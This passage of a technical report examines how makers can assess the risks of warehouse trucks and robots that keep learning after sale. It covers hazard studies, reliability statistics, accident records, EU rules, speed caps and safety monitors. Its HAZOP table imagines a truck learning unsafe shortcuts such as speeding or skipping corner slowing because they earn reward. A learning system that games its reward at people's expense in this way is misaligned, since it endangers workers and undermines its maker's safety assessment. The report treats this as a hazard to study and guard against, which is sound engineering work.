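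The comparison also changes the guarding along with the routing. ISO's fixed-route vehicle works in a space where guards keep people out, while its self-routing vehicle works where people may be anywhere. Removing the guards and leaving the routes fixed would create much of the extra risk. ISO also did not specify whether the self-routing vehicle keeps learning after sale, so the comparison cannot show how much risk continued learning adds.

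A designer can sometimes judge every permitted behaviour by assuming the worst case. ISO described contact between people and the self-routing vehicle as "undetermined", meaning that the designer cannot estimate how often they will meet. The designer can instead assume that a person may be standing anywhere at any time. The imaginary truck needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/2.4 metres to stop from a speed of *v* m/s, so its 1.3 m scanner field is long enough for speeds up to about 1.26 m/s. Below that speed, the truck can stop for a stationary person ahead whatever route it has learned.

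The calculation depends on the brakes, however, and ISO noted that AI makes brake wear only partly predictable. Suppose the truck learns to accelerate and brake more often, and the worn brakes take 1.0 m/s off its speed every second instead of 1.2. At 1.2 m/s it then needs

(0.5 × 1.2) + 1.2²/(2 × 1.0) = 1.32 m

to stop, which is 2 cm more than the field. The truck has kept to its speed limit and still become unsafe, so the worst case has to include the most worn brakes that the maintenance schedule allows.

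A speed cap and conventional sensors do not change as the vehicle learns. But ISO excluded safety systems that use AI, so its conclusion does not cover a vehicle that detects people with a learned model.

The argument therefore works for a machine with reliable outer limits, conventional safety functions and an acceptable worst case. It does not address the Commission's concern about machines that develop beyond what the designer considered, because ISO excluded those from its report. Manufacturers can still use the five premises as a design brief, though this limits what the machine can learn. For example, a truck that may not exceed 1.26 m/s can learn better routes but has almost no room to learn a better speed.

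### Guide words for what a truck may learn

Assuming the worst protects people only against hazards that somebody has thought of, so the manufacturer needs a systematic way to look for hazards. One of the best-known methods is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers developed for chemical plants. A team takes each quantity in the design, such as the flow in a pipe, and combines it with a standard set of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. For each plausible combination, such as "reverse flow", the team records the causes, the consequences and what to do about the problem.

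In a chemical plant, the cause may be a fault such as a stuck valve. With a learning machine, the team can also ask what reward or experience could teach the machine to deviate in this way. Part of such a study for the truck might look like this:

| Quantity and guide word | What the truck might learn | What could teach it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: more | To exceed 1.2 m/s in the long aisle | Quick deliveries earn more, and the aisle is usually empty | It cannot stop within the scanner's field |
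| Route: other than | To drive past the packing benches | This route is 15 seconds shorter | It hits someone who steps back |
| Slowing at corners: no | To take blind corners at full speed | Two months of training in open aisles | It hits someone coming the other way |
| Turning: early | To turn before it has cleared the racking | Each early turn saves a moment | Its rear end crushes someone against the racking |
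| Direction: reverse | To back out of dead ends | Turning round takes longer | It hits someone behind it, where the scanner does not reach |
| Departure: before | To leave before a worker has finished unloading | Waiting loses points | It runs over the worker's foot |

The word "reverse" is useful here because the maker had little reason to consider driving backwards in its original analysis. At that time, the truck followed fixed routes, which did not necessarily include dead ends.

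A HAZOP team looks for departures from what the designer intended, which is difficult when nobody has written the intention down. Salay and colleagues point out that a training set often replaces a specification and is necessarily incomplete. Some abilities, such as recognising a pedestrian, may be impossible to specify fully, so they recommend partial specifications, for example that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall. The truck's reward specifies what earns points but not how the truck should drive, so the team would first have to write down where it may go, how fast, and where it must slow down.

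The number of combinations also grows quickly. Eleven guide words and eight quantities make 88, and if the answers could differ between 20 areas of the warehouse, the team has 1,760 to consider.

### Unsafe commands

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It starts from the idea that people can get hurt even when every part works correctly, if a command is wrong for the situation. The analysts decide which losses to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then look for unsafe control actions by asking whether it could be dangerous to give each command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could arise.

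This suits a learning machine because the analysts can include the learning procedure in the diagram. The truck's policy commands the motor and brakes, and the learning procedure in turn changes the policy. An update to the policy can therefore count as a command:

| How the command could be unsafe | The policy's command to brake | The learning procedure's update |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The truck does not slow at a blind corner | The truck keeps its night-time speed after the owner starts a night shift |
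| It is present | The truck stops suddenly and its load slides off | The new policy no longer slows at corners |
| The timing is wrong | The truck slows only after someone has stepped out | The policy changes after too few trips to justify it |
| The duration is wrong | The truck releases the brake before the person has moved away | Training continues on records from an old layout |

The questions in the right-hand column are among those a manufacturer can best answer before sale. The manufacturer designed the learning procedure and can decide how many trips an update needs and which records to discard, though it cannot know exactly which policy the truck will have in two years.

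### What the searches find and miss

Dogramadzi and colleagues found an important weakness in guide words when they analysed a design for a robot waiter at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The robot was to take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and bring it to the customer. In six sessions between April and June 2011, the researchers applied a set of software guide words, related to those of HAZOP, to the robot's tasks. The work was so slow that they covered only part of the design.

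They found many internal errors, such as the arm driving into the table or the gripper letting a cup slip and spilling the drink. But the guide words did not lead them to things in the room that had nothing to do with serving drinks. If the robot crossed the room too fast, the harm would depend on whether it hit a chair or a child, and the method did not prompt them to ask who or what might be there. They warned that guide words look complete, so a manufacturer could conclude that its analysis is complete too. They had noticed the same omission in published analyses of a walking aid and of a therapy robot for disabled children, the latter done with HAZOP.

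The proposed remedy is an environmental survey, which analysts carry out before they look for internal errors. They divide everything the robot could encounter into three groups: features of the environment, such as floors and lighting; objects without a purpose of their own; and agents, which are people, animals and other machines. They sort objects by shape, as points, lines, surfaces or volumes, because every object has some shape, while a list of named objects would never end. For each item they ask how the robot should interact with it, how that could go wrong and who could be hurt.

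The trials were small. Four people surveyed the robot waiter's surroundings in less than two hours and found, among other things, that it could slip on a wet floor or fall at a doorstep. Another group thought of fires, exposed cables and sheer drops for a search-and-rescue robot. In the longest trial, a master's student studied a robot that guides elderly people round a care home. The student's list included pets, spilt beads, people on stretchers and children playing with the robot.

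Participants said the survey made them think of things they might otherwise have missed. They also found the form confusing, left one column out and needed help from the researchers. The search-and-rescue trial suffered because nobody involved knew enough about rescue work, and the student compiled the care-home list without surveying a home. No trial compared the survey with another method on the same robot or counted the hazards that each missed. The evidence shows that a survey can reveal hazards that guide words miss, but not how many hazards remain. The researchers thought STAMP, the theory of accidents on which STPA rests, might also help find encounters outside a robot's task, but they had not tried it.

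A survey for the learning truck would have to cover every place the truck can reach, including those its present routes avoid. It should include a visit at night, when a cleaner may be in the long aisle. The analysts could also ask how each group of people may change their behaviour once they are used to the truck. The original survey omits this question, but without it the analysts could miss the loop in which workers step aside and the truck speeds up.

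Dogramadzi and colleagues believed that manufacturers could use their method to support a claim to have found all reasonably foreseeable hazards only for fairly simple robots, with few tasks and predictable surroundings. For more sophisticated robots, they expected too many possible encounters for anyone to make that claim credibly. They suggested that such a robot would have to recognise new features and develop suitable safety functions while in use, perhaps by learning. Such learning might deal with hazards that the designers missed, but the manufacturer would then have to assess another learning process, in the part of the machine that protects people.

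### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Car makers have a standard for hazards that remain after such searches, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, or that people misuse in a foreseeable way. The older standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, defines a hazard as harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues criticised this definition in 2017 because people can get hurt without any malfunction, for example when drivers stop paying attention because they overestimate the automatic steering.

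ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The developers improve the design to deal with known unsafe scenarios, and look for unknown unsafe ones through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. They can never show that they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining ones are rare enough.

Supporting that argument by testing takes a long time. Suppose the truck's maker runs it for 10,000 hours without meeting a new unsafe scenario. If conditions stay steady, the maker can be 95% confident that such scenarios occur less than about once in 3,300 hours. A fleet of 100 trucks, each working 16 hours a day, drives 1,600 hours a day, so it could still meet one about every two days.

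Continued learning can also make a safe scenario unsafe after the maker has tested it. In the loop with the workers, the truck could at first stop for a person standing at the edge of its scanner's field, but a few weeks later it could not. The maker already knew about this scenario and had correctly recorded it as safe.

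## What is missing when a risk has not been assessed

A truck that learns to drive faster than its maker considered poses an unassessed risk, meaning nobody has identified the hazard or estimated the probability and severity of the harm.

An unassessed risk may be large or small. Suppose one truck learns to avoid the packing benches because people there slow it down, while another learns to drive past the benches faster. The first has probably become safer and the second more dangerous, but the risk from each is unassessed until somebody examines its new behaviour.

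Somebody has estimated both high risks and accepted risks, and has judged the accepted ones low enough to leave alone. A residual risk is one that remains after the protective measures, such as the risk that someone steps out from behind the racking too close to the truck for it to stop. The maker knows about this risk and has to warn users about it.

It is easy to treat an unassessed risk as a low one, especially when the original analysis gave a reassuring figure. The reliability researcher Strigini (2025) showed with a short calculation why a small doubt about an analysis matters so much. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in 10 million per mission. There is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, and in that case the chance of an accident could be as high as one in 100. Overall, the chance is

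(0.9 × 0.0000001) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Strigini also pointed out that a weaker backup claim can help. If other facts show that the chance is at most one in 10,000 even when the main analysis is wrong, the overall figure falls to about one in 100,000. These numbers are only illustrations, but a truck that has changed its behaviour since the analysis gives its maker a good reason to doubt the original figure.

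The manufacturer uses the risk assessment to choose protective measures, write instructions and plan tests, and all of these can become unsuitable when the machine's behaviour changes. So when a risk has not been assessed, more is missing than the estimate itself, which is often no finer than "low" or "high".

### A scanner field that is too short

The truck's stopping distance depends on its speed and its brakes:

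stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is how quickly they slow the truck. The earlier examples used a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 1.2 m/s². Suppose this truck's brakes act sooner, after 0.3 seconds, but more gently, at 1 m/s². The stopping distances are:

at 1.2 m/s: (0.3 × 1.2) + 1.2²/2 = 1.08 m

at 1.8 m/s: (0.3 × 1.8) + 1.8²/2 = 2.16 m

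At the speed the maker assessed, the 1.3 m field leaves 22 cm to spare. A 12% rise in speed, to about 1.34 m/s, uses up that margin. If the truck learns to drive 50% faster, it needs twice the distance to stop.

Now suppose someone is standing still at the far edge of the field when the truck approaches at 1.8 m/s. The truck covers 0.54 m before the brakes act and has 0.76 m left in which to slow down. It reaches the person at

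√(1.8² − 2 × 1 × 0.76) ≈ 1.3 m/s

Even after braking as hard as it can, the truck hits the person at more than the top speed in the maker's assessment, so the impact is harder than it would have been if the assessed truck had not braked.

The calculation assumes a dry, level floor, steady braking, a load that stays in place and a person who does not move. If she were walking towards the truck, even the assessed truck could hit her before it stopped. A longer field, sized for the truck's top speed, would have prevented the collision with the stationary person.

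A routine check might not reveal the problem, because the scanner still detects people at 1.3 m and the brakes still act after 0.3 seconds. A technician who tests them separately will find that both meet their specifications.

The other protective measures also become less effective. The truck has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 1.8 m/s as at 1.2 m/s, and the brakes have to absorb it at each stop. If brake wear is proportional to energy, the pads will last less than half as long as the maker assumed when it set the service interval. The floor lines may add to the danger once the truck leaves its old routes, because someone standing outside them will think she is out of its way.

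### What the people on site know

The truck's manual might explain that the truck follows marked routes at walking pace and stops for people in front of it. The warehouse then trains its staff accordingly, for example to keep pallets off the routes and to cross them only at certain points.

EU law also requires employers to assess the risks in their own workplaces. An employer that buys a truck depends heavily on the manufacturer's information, because it has few other ways to learn how long the scanner's field is or what floor conditions the manufacturer tested the brakes on. If the truck then learns new routes and speeds, the manual, the training and the employer's assessment no longer match how it operates.

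The employer's supervisors see the truck every day, and may realise before the maker does that it now drives past the packing benches. But they may not know that a 1.3 m field is too short for a truck travelling at 1.8 m/s, and they may be pleased that deliveries arrive sooner. The maker's engineers know the braking figures but may never visit the warehouse. Someone has to combine the supervisors' observations with the engineers' figures to recognise the danger.

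*Emergent Risks to Workplace Safety* (Jansen, van der Beek and colleagues, 2018) examined robots that share a workspace with people, on behalf of the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. It warned that self-learning software, combined with greater mobility and freedom to decide, could eventually make robots less predictable to the people working with them. It also acknowledged that designers cannot foresee everything. The warning was a prediction based on published research, eight interviews and a workshop, and the study did not measure how workers fared beside learning robots.

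At the workshop, robot makers, installers and users worked through two imagined events: a robot colliding with a person, and an incident that made people distrust the robot. Distrust is a safety problem because instructions protect only the people who follow them. A worker who has seen the truck leave its marked route may stop paying attention to the lines, even in aisles where the truck still follows them.

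### What failure-free hours can show

A maker can also support its risk estimate with a record of safe operation. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the maker needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

*T* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

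For a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, this comes to about 3 million hours. The 95% means that if the true rate were one per million hours or higher, a period this long without a dangerous failure would occur at most one time in 20.

Stricter targets require much more failure-free operation. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the same formula to self-driving cars, with a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles. The result, doubled as a safety margin, is 844 million failure-free miles.

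A fleet of 500 trucks, each working 16 hours a day, accumulates 8,000 hours a day and would need about 375 days to reach 3 million hours. These hours can be added together only if all the trucks use the same policy throughout and work in similar conditions.

If the maker retrains the policy every night and sends it to the whole fleet, each version works for only 8,000 hours before the next one replaces it. Without any failures, those hours support a claim of fewer than

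3/8,000 ≈ 3.7 in 10,000 failures per hour

which is about 370 times weaker than the original target. At that rate the fleet would average three dangerous failures a day, so a single clean day is weak evidence of safety. The position is worse if each truck learns separately. A version then works for only 16 hours, which is enough to support a claim of fewer than about one failure every five hours.

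*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot's memory can also change while its weights stay the same. A maker that counted hours by the policy file alone could therefore overestimate how much evidence it has for the truck.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from another direction. They asked how long software is likely to go on working after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours after *T* hours without failure is

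*T*/(*T* + *t*)

After 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, the fleet has a 99.7% chance of getting through the next day's 8,000 hours without one. After only one day without a dangerous failure, the chance is 50%, assuming the policy stays the same on the second day.

Makers usually know more than this formula assumes. They may have built similar trucks before, or tested the policy thoroughly in a simulator. Littlewood and Strigini allowed for such knowledge but found that it must be very strong and well founded to make up for a short record. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000 hours, must essentially believe in that chance before the test begins.

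As the truck learns by correcting its mistakes, its record may improve more and more slowly, because the gains from finding and removing software faults tend to shrink. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the total testing time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. The most frequent faults appear first, so those that remain are rarer and take longer to find.

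A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time without trouble seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. Overnight retraining raises the same difficulty and adds another, because nobody chooses the individual changes or knows exactly what each one is meant to correct.

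### When earlier evidence still counts

A manufacturer could reasonably object that tonight's policy is almost the same as last night's. If the truck brakes and steers as before, discarding a year's experience because a few weights changed slightly seems wasteful.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts experience in use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They thought one could fairly call this rule too harsh. Small changes only rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record should still count for something, though it is hard to work out how much.

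To use the old record, the maker first has to compare what the old and new policies do and show that the difference is small. Showing that the weights changed only slightly is not enough. Making a steel bracket slightly thinner usually makes it slightly weaker, but software can respond very differently to two inputs that are almost the same.

For example, the maker could replay 10,000 recorded situations through both policies. If the policies choose the same action every time, and the situations are a fair sample, the maker can be 95% confident that they differ in fewer than about three situations in 10,000. But a truck that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so the policies could still differ about 11 times an hour. Even one different decision could take the truck somewhere the old policy never went, which the recordings would not cover.

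The maker might instead argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The argument is most convincing when engineers leave the old system unchanged and add an independent monitor that can stop the machine. The new system then fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed, whatever the old failure rate was. The addition could still contain a design error, but Salako and colleagues considered this unlikely. Retraining offers no comparable guarantee, because the new policy may fail in situations that the old one handled safely.

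Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, worked out how much confidence an old record can provide. Let φ be the maker's confidence that the change did not make the vehicle less safe, whatever the old version's failure rate was. Let *p* be the highest acceptable chance of failure per trip, and ε a lower chance that the developers were aiming for. Even if the old version had completed an unlimited number of trips without failure, the confidence that the maker can safely claim in the new version after *n* failure-free trips is only

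φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The formula compares two possibilities. Either the change was harmless and the vehicle fails at the low rate ε, or it was harmful and the vehicle fails at the rate *p*, just often enough to be unacceptable. Before the new version has made any trips, *n* is zero and the formula reduces to φ. A maker that is 90% sure the change was harmless therefore starts with 90% confidence, however long the old record is. If *p* is one in 1,000 and ε is one in 10,000, 1,000 failure-free trips raise this to about 96%.

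The old record therefore cannot remove doubts about the change itself, and these doubts accumulate when the machine changes every night. Suppose the maker is 99.9% sure that each update does no harm. If the chances of a harmful update are independent from night to night, the maker can be only about 69% sure that none of the year's 365 updates did harm. A later update might repair the damage, but the maker would need evidence of that too.

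Confidence in a new policy also depends on exactly what improvement the maker can claim. A maker may know only that its new policies are usually safer than its old ones, without knowing that this holds however safe the old policy was. Under that weaker assumption, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues showed that further safe experience with the old policy can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because the safer the old policy turns out to be, the more easily the new one could be worse.

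A maker cannot freely reuse the old version's figures for a new version, even if it is certain that the new one is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, proved that it is too optimistic to use beliefs about the old system as the starting point for judging the new system's test results. One reason is that an improvement can make a fault harder to find.

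Suppose the old truck had a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of taking one blind corner in ten too fast. If the maker assumes the same odds for the new truck and then sees it take 100 corners safely, it will conclude that the new truck is almost certainly perfect, because a truck with that fault would almost never pass this test. But the retraining may have reduced the fault to one corner in 100. The new truck is certainly no worse than the old one, yet a truck with the reduced fault would pass the test 37% of the time. After 100 safe corners, there would still be about a 27% chance that the new truck had the reduced fault.

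A machine's surroundings can change as well as its software. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much evidence a self-driving car's winter driving provides about its summer driving. In their example, difficult conditions made up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then provided as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The researchers chose these figures as an illustration and kept the car's software the same. They left software updates, which matter most for a learning truck, to future work.

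The belief that new conditions will be no harder can also be wrong. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which measures the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5. Ariane 5 failed on its first flight in 1996, and Littlewood and colleagues cite the reuse as a famous case of this mistake.

A maker does not need evidence for a machine's whole life before it sells the first one. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain this with aircraft. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, although the whole fleet may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights. To certify it, the authorities need enough confidence only for the first six months or so, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass safely, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo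 and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose introducing new systems in a similar way, with each increase in scale justified by safe operation so far.

The same reasoning could apply to learned updates if the maker tried each one on a few trucks first. The maker would have to leave each version in use long enough to build up a record, which it cannot do if a new version arrives every night. Littlewood and Strigini also warned against assuming that a series of small improvements must make a product safer. In some large programs, engineers have reached the point where another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

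Statistically, a maker can therefore justify keeping some of the old record, and how much depends on how well it can show that the change was harmless. Most of this research comes from a group at City, University of London, and its collaborators, and the examples generally use invented figures. A maker of learning trucks could use the mathematics to work out what follows from a given level of confidence, but it would still need data on how often retraining makes a truck more dangerous.

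### Injuries and near misses

Accident records could provide such data if they showed which injuries followed a learned change. Two entries in The Machine Record, an online register of machine incidents, show how hard it can be to tell whether an injury did. Both entries are based on documents from the US workplace safety regulator.

The first case comes close to the danger a learning truck would pose. On 24 May 2019, a worker was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless vehicle for moving goods. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, someone had changed the vehicle's software so that an area it had been kept out of was marked "free". The vehicle put down a pallet of tiles where the woman was working and pinned her between two pallets, dislocating and fracturing her hip. A colleague tried the emergency stop at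 the back of the vehicle, but it failed.

In this case a person changed the software, so the harm did not come from learning. But a truck that learned to treat the same area as free could hurt someone in the same way, and investigators would find no edit to the program.

The second entry, The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, concerns a man who was working on one automated vehicle on 12 June 2021 when another approached and hit him with its forks. The summary gives no reason for the second vehicle's movement, which could have been caused by an ordinary program, a faulty sensor or something else. It also gives no indication of whether the vehicle could learn.

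A fuller investigation might not settle the matter either. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. It concludes that continued learning, along with the opacity and unpredictability of some AI systems, could make the cause of an injury hard to prove, even for an expert with access to the documentation, logs and training data. If a truck retrains every night and nobody keeps the old copies, the policy that caused an injury may be gone by the next morning. Engineers still disagree about the part the adaptive controller played in the loss of X-15-3, despite a two-month inquiry, and a warehouse injury is unlikely to receive as much attention.

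A company's own logs may contain more detail, but they can still mislead an assessor if they don't record the kind of failure. Suppose a truck's safety monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. Four unnecessary stops may mainly waste time, but four failures to stop for a person could have killed someone. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

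Near misses are harder still to count. If the monitor stops the truck and nothing happens, the log does not show whether a collision would have followed. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, using a model of how the vehicle and the people nearby would have moved. If workers have learned to jump out of the truck's way, the monitor may never have to act, and then the log will contain no near misses.

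Official statistics in Europe have a different weakness, because someone searching them by code could not separate an injury caused by a learned person detector from one caused by a badly designed steel guard. The European Commission's *Guidance to the Member States for the collection of the data* (2024) explains how governments should report accidents and defects, partly so that the Commission can decide which machines belong in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. It matches each category of machine with a code from the EU's accident statistics. Both categories of self-evolving safety functions have the code 16.01, "Safety devices - on machines", which also covers guards for transmission shafts, conventional devices that detect people, and the logic units that control safety functions.

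The truck that learned to drive faster may fit neither category, and the guidance lists no code for a machine that has changed its behaviour through learning.

The reporting form leaves a careful official some room to describe what happened. It has a box of up to 500 words for the causes of accidents and serious close calls in each category, and another for further information, such as the share of accidents that involved modified machines. But an official can report learning as a cause only if the original investigator asked about it. The accident counts also leave out minor injuries at work, since an accident that is neither fatal nor serious counts only if the victim goes to hospital or misses at least four days of work.

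These reports also come out well after the accidents they cover. The first were due by 20 July 2025 and covered accidents from 2019 to 2023. The next are due in 2030 and will cover 2024 to 2028. Injuries from 2025 and 2026, when more robots had begun to learn in use, may therefore not appear in them until 2030.

Few machines keep learning after sale yet, so even a serious problem might cause only a handful of injuries. If 1,000 learning trucks each worked 16 hours a day for 300 days a year, they would run 4.8 million hours in total. At one injury per million hours, there would be about five injuries a year, and these could easily go unnoticed among ordinary truck accidents.

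The European Commission asks governments that report zero accidents to state whether there were none or whether they lacked data. A government that relied on the existing codes would have no sound basis for saying that learned behaviour had caused no injuries.

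## Keeping learned behaviour within assessed limits

A manufacturer can avoid some of these difficulties by assessing the limits within which a machine learns, instead of every behaviour it might learn. Suppose a separate device keeps the truck below a fixed speed, and the truck is acceptably safe at any lower speed, wherever it can go. The manufacturer then doesn't need to know what the policy will be next month. It can also gather evidence about the device for years, because the device stays the same while the policy changes every night.

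Keeping learned behaviour within assessed limits fails as a strategy if the machine can exceed the limits, or if some behaviour within them is dangerous. Wider limits let the machine learn more, but they also increase the range of behaviour the manufacturer has to assess.

### The rules in section 1.2.1

The European Union wrote a version of this strategy into section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". In practice the manufacturer defines that space when it sets the machine's limits, so the rule is only as strict as the definition. If the truck's maker chooses the whole warehouse floor, the truck can drive past the packing benches without breaking the rule. The rule also doesn't limit speed, so a truck doing 1.8 m/s in its usual aisle is still inside its space.

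Another rule in the same section applies to all control systems. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment and prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in any way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The rule expressly includes the learning phase, so a truck may not learn to shorten its scanner's field to avoid needless stops.

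This rule is more workable if it is read as letting the machine change its settings as long as the manufacturer has assessed the worst result and protected people against it. A literal reading could forbid almost all learning on a shared floor, because a moving truck is a hazard and any new route may bring it near someone, which is a hazardous situation. The legislators can hardly have meant that, since the same section sets conditions for machines that evolve.

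The Regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine so that it stays inherently safe, but it does not define correction. A stop button alone is probably not enough, because the truck would do the same thing again after a restart. Restoring an earlier policy would be a correction, but if only the maker's server can do it, the owner cannot correct the truck while the network is down.

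The section also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to be able to record data on their safety decisions. This data must be kept for a year, and a log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. Both records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. A learned policy that only chooses routes is not a safety system, so the one-year rule may not cover the decisions that took the truck past the benches.

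### Guards and a speed cap

The simplest limit is a fixed guard, which people can open or remove only with tools. A robot arm behind a strong fence can safely learn any movement, provided nobody is inside and nothing gets out. The maker has to build the fence to withstand the hardest blow and contain the longest throw that the motors can produce, because the arm may later move much more forcefully than it did when sold.

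Opening a door in a guard must stop the machine. If someone could reach the moving parts before they stop, a lock must also keep the door shut until the danger has passed. Suppose a person can reach the arm half a second after opening the door. The door needs no lock if the arm stops in 0.4 seconds, but it does need one if the arm learns to move faster and takes 0.6 seconds to stop. Before sale, the maker can check whether the door will need a lock by measuring the arm's stopping time at the motors' top speed with the heaviest load.

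For a truck among people, the nearest equivalent is a fixed speed cap with a scanner field to match. With a braking delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², a truck capped at 2 m/s needs

(0.3 × 2) + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.6 m

to stop. The 1.3 m field from the original design would be half the length needed. A 3 m field would leave enough margin for wear to reduce the braking to about 0.83 m/s².

With this field, the truck can learn any route and any speed up to 2 m/s and still stop for a stationary person ahead. Someone walking towards it at 1.2 m/s would cover another 2.8 m in the 2.3 seconds before it stopped, so the maker would need a field of about 5.4 m to protect that person too. A field that long would often stop the truck for people in no danger, and the owner might be tempted to shorten it. The maker could instead use an outer field that slows the truck and an inner one that stops it.

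The calculation assumes that the truck cannot exceed the cap. If the cap is set only in the software that runs the policy, a faulty update could remove it. A separate circuit that measures wheel speed and cuts the power above 2 m/s is much harder for an update to disturb. The cap also does not protect people beside or behind the truck, where the scanner does not reach, or stop a load from sliding off in a sharp turn.

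### Safety functions that do not learn

The speed circuit and the scanner are conventional safety functions around a machine that learns. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement and two others: AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one.

A conventional safety function protects people from bad learning only if it is independent of the learned software. It needs its own sensors, its own way of stopping the machine, and settings that the learning procedure cannot change. Suppose the scanner's braking program shares a computer with the policy, and replacing the policy with a larger one slows the computer. The braking program is unchanged, but the brakes now act after 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. At 2 m/s, the truck travels an extra metre before it starts to slow.

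Such functions are also crude. A laser scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the truck stops for both. A learned detector could let the truck pass the pallet and stop only for people, but the manufacturer would have to show that the detector was safe.

### Handing over to a simple controller

A less restrictive approach lets the learned policy drive until the machine nears a dangerous state. A monitor checks each action and, when necessary, switches control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. For the truck, the backup can be full braking in a straight line.

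The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the truck is moving at 1.8 m/s and could accelerate at 0.5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second. If the truck began braking now, it would need 2.16 m. But if the monitor allows one more action and the policy accelerates, the truck will travel 0.18 m, reach 1.85 m/s and then need 2.27 m. The monitor must therefore hand over unless at least 2.45 m is clear ahead:

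0.18 + 2.27 = 2.45 m

If the monitor applies this test at every step, the truck can always stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle that the monitor can detect, whatever the policy has learned. The remaining margin is the clear distance minus the distance needed to stop. Engineers call a function that measures such a margin a control barrier function, and the monitor keeps its value from falling below zero.

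The guarantee holds only if the figures in the calculation are correct. If someone spills oil and the braking falls to 0.5 m/s², the truck needs 3.78 m to stop from 1.8 m/s, and the monitor will act too late. Zhou and colleagues found similar conditions throughout their survey of self-improving robots. Barrier functions need a valid model of the machine and enough control to stay in the safe region, and switching to a backup works only from a state from which the backup can recover.

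Stopping a robot does not always make it safe, because a humanoid that cuts its motors falls over, possibly onto someone. A backup system called SafeFall predicts when a fall is unavoidable and switches to a learned policy for falling with less damage. Nguyen and colleagues report that it was tested on a full-sized humanoid pulled over with a rope at 3 m/s. SafeFall protects the robot's vulnerable parts, but this does not necessarily protect a person underneath.

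Nguyen and colleagues also describe a Unitree G1 humanoid that combined a learned controller with an interpretable planner for where to put its feet. It crossed a 20 cm wide beam twenty times without failing. This is a good result for a difficult movement, but twenty successes rule out only failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence, and a safety function needs far stronger evidence.

A monitor can also hide a deteriorating policy. If the policy directs the truck toward people more often each month and the monitor stops it every time, no accidents are recorded, but safety depends more and more on the monitor. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the logs to separate the actions a policy proposed from those the robot carried out.

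### Limits inside the learning

Constrained learning trains the policy to avoid bad actions rather than blocking them, usually by keeping the expected level of violations below a ceiling. Coursey and colleagues measured how much this helps when a machine's body changes. Their two simulated running robots lost and regained legs, and each had a speed limit. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with two methods that take the limit into account.

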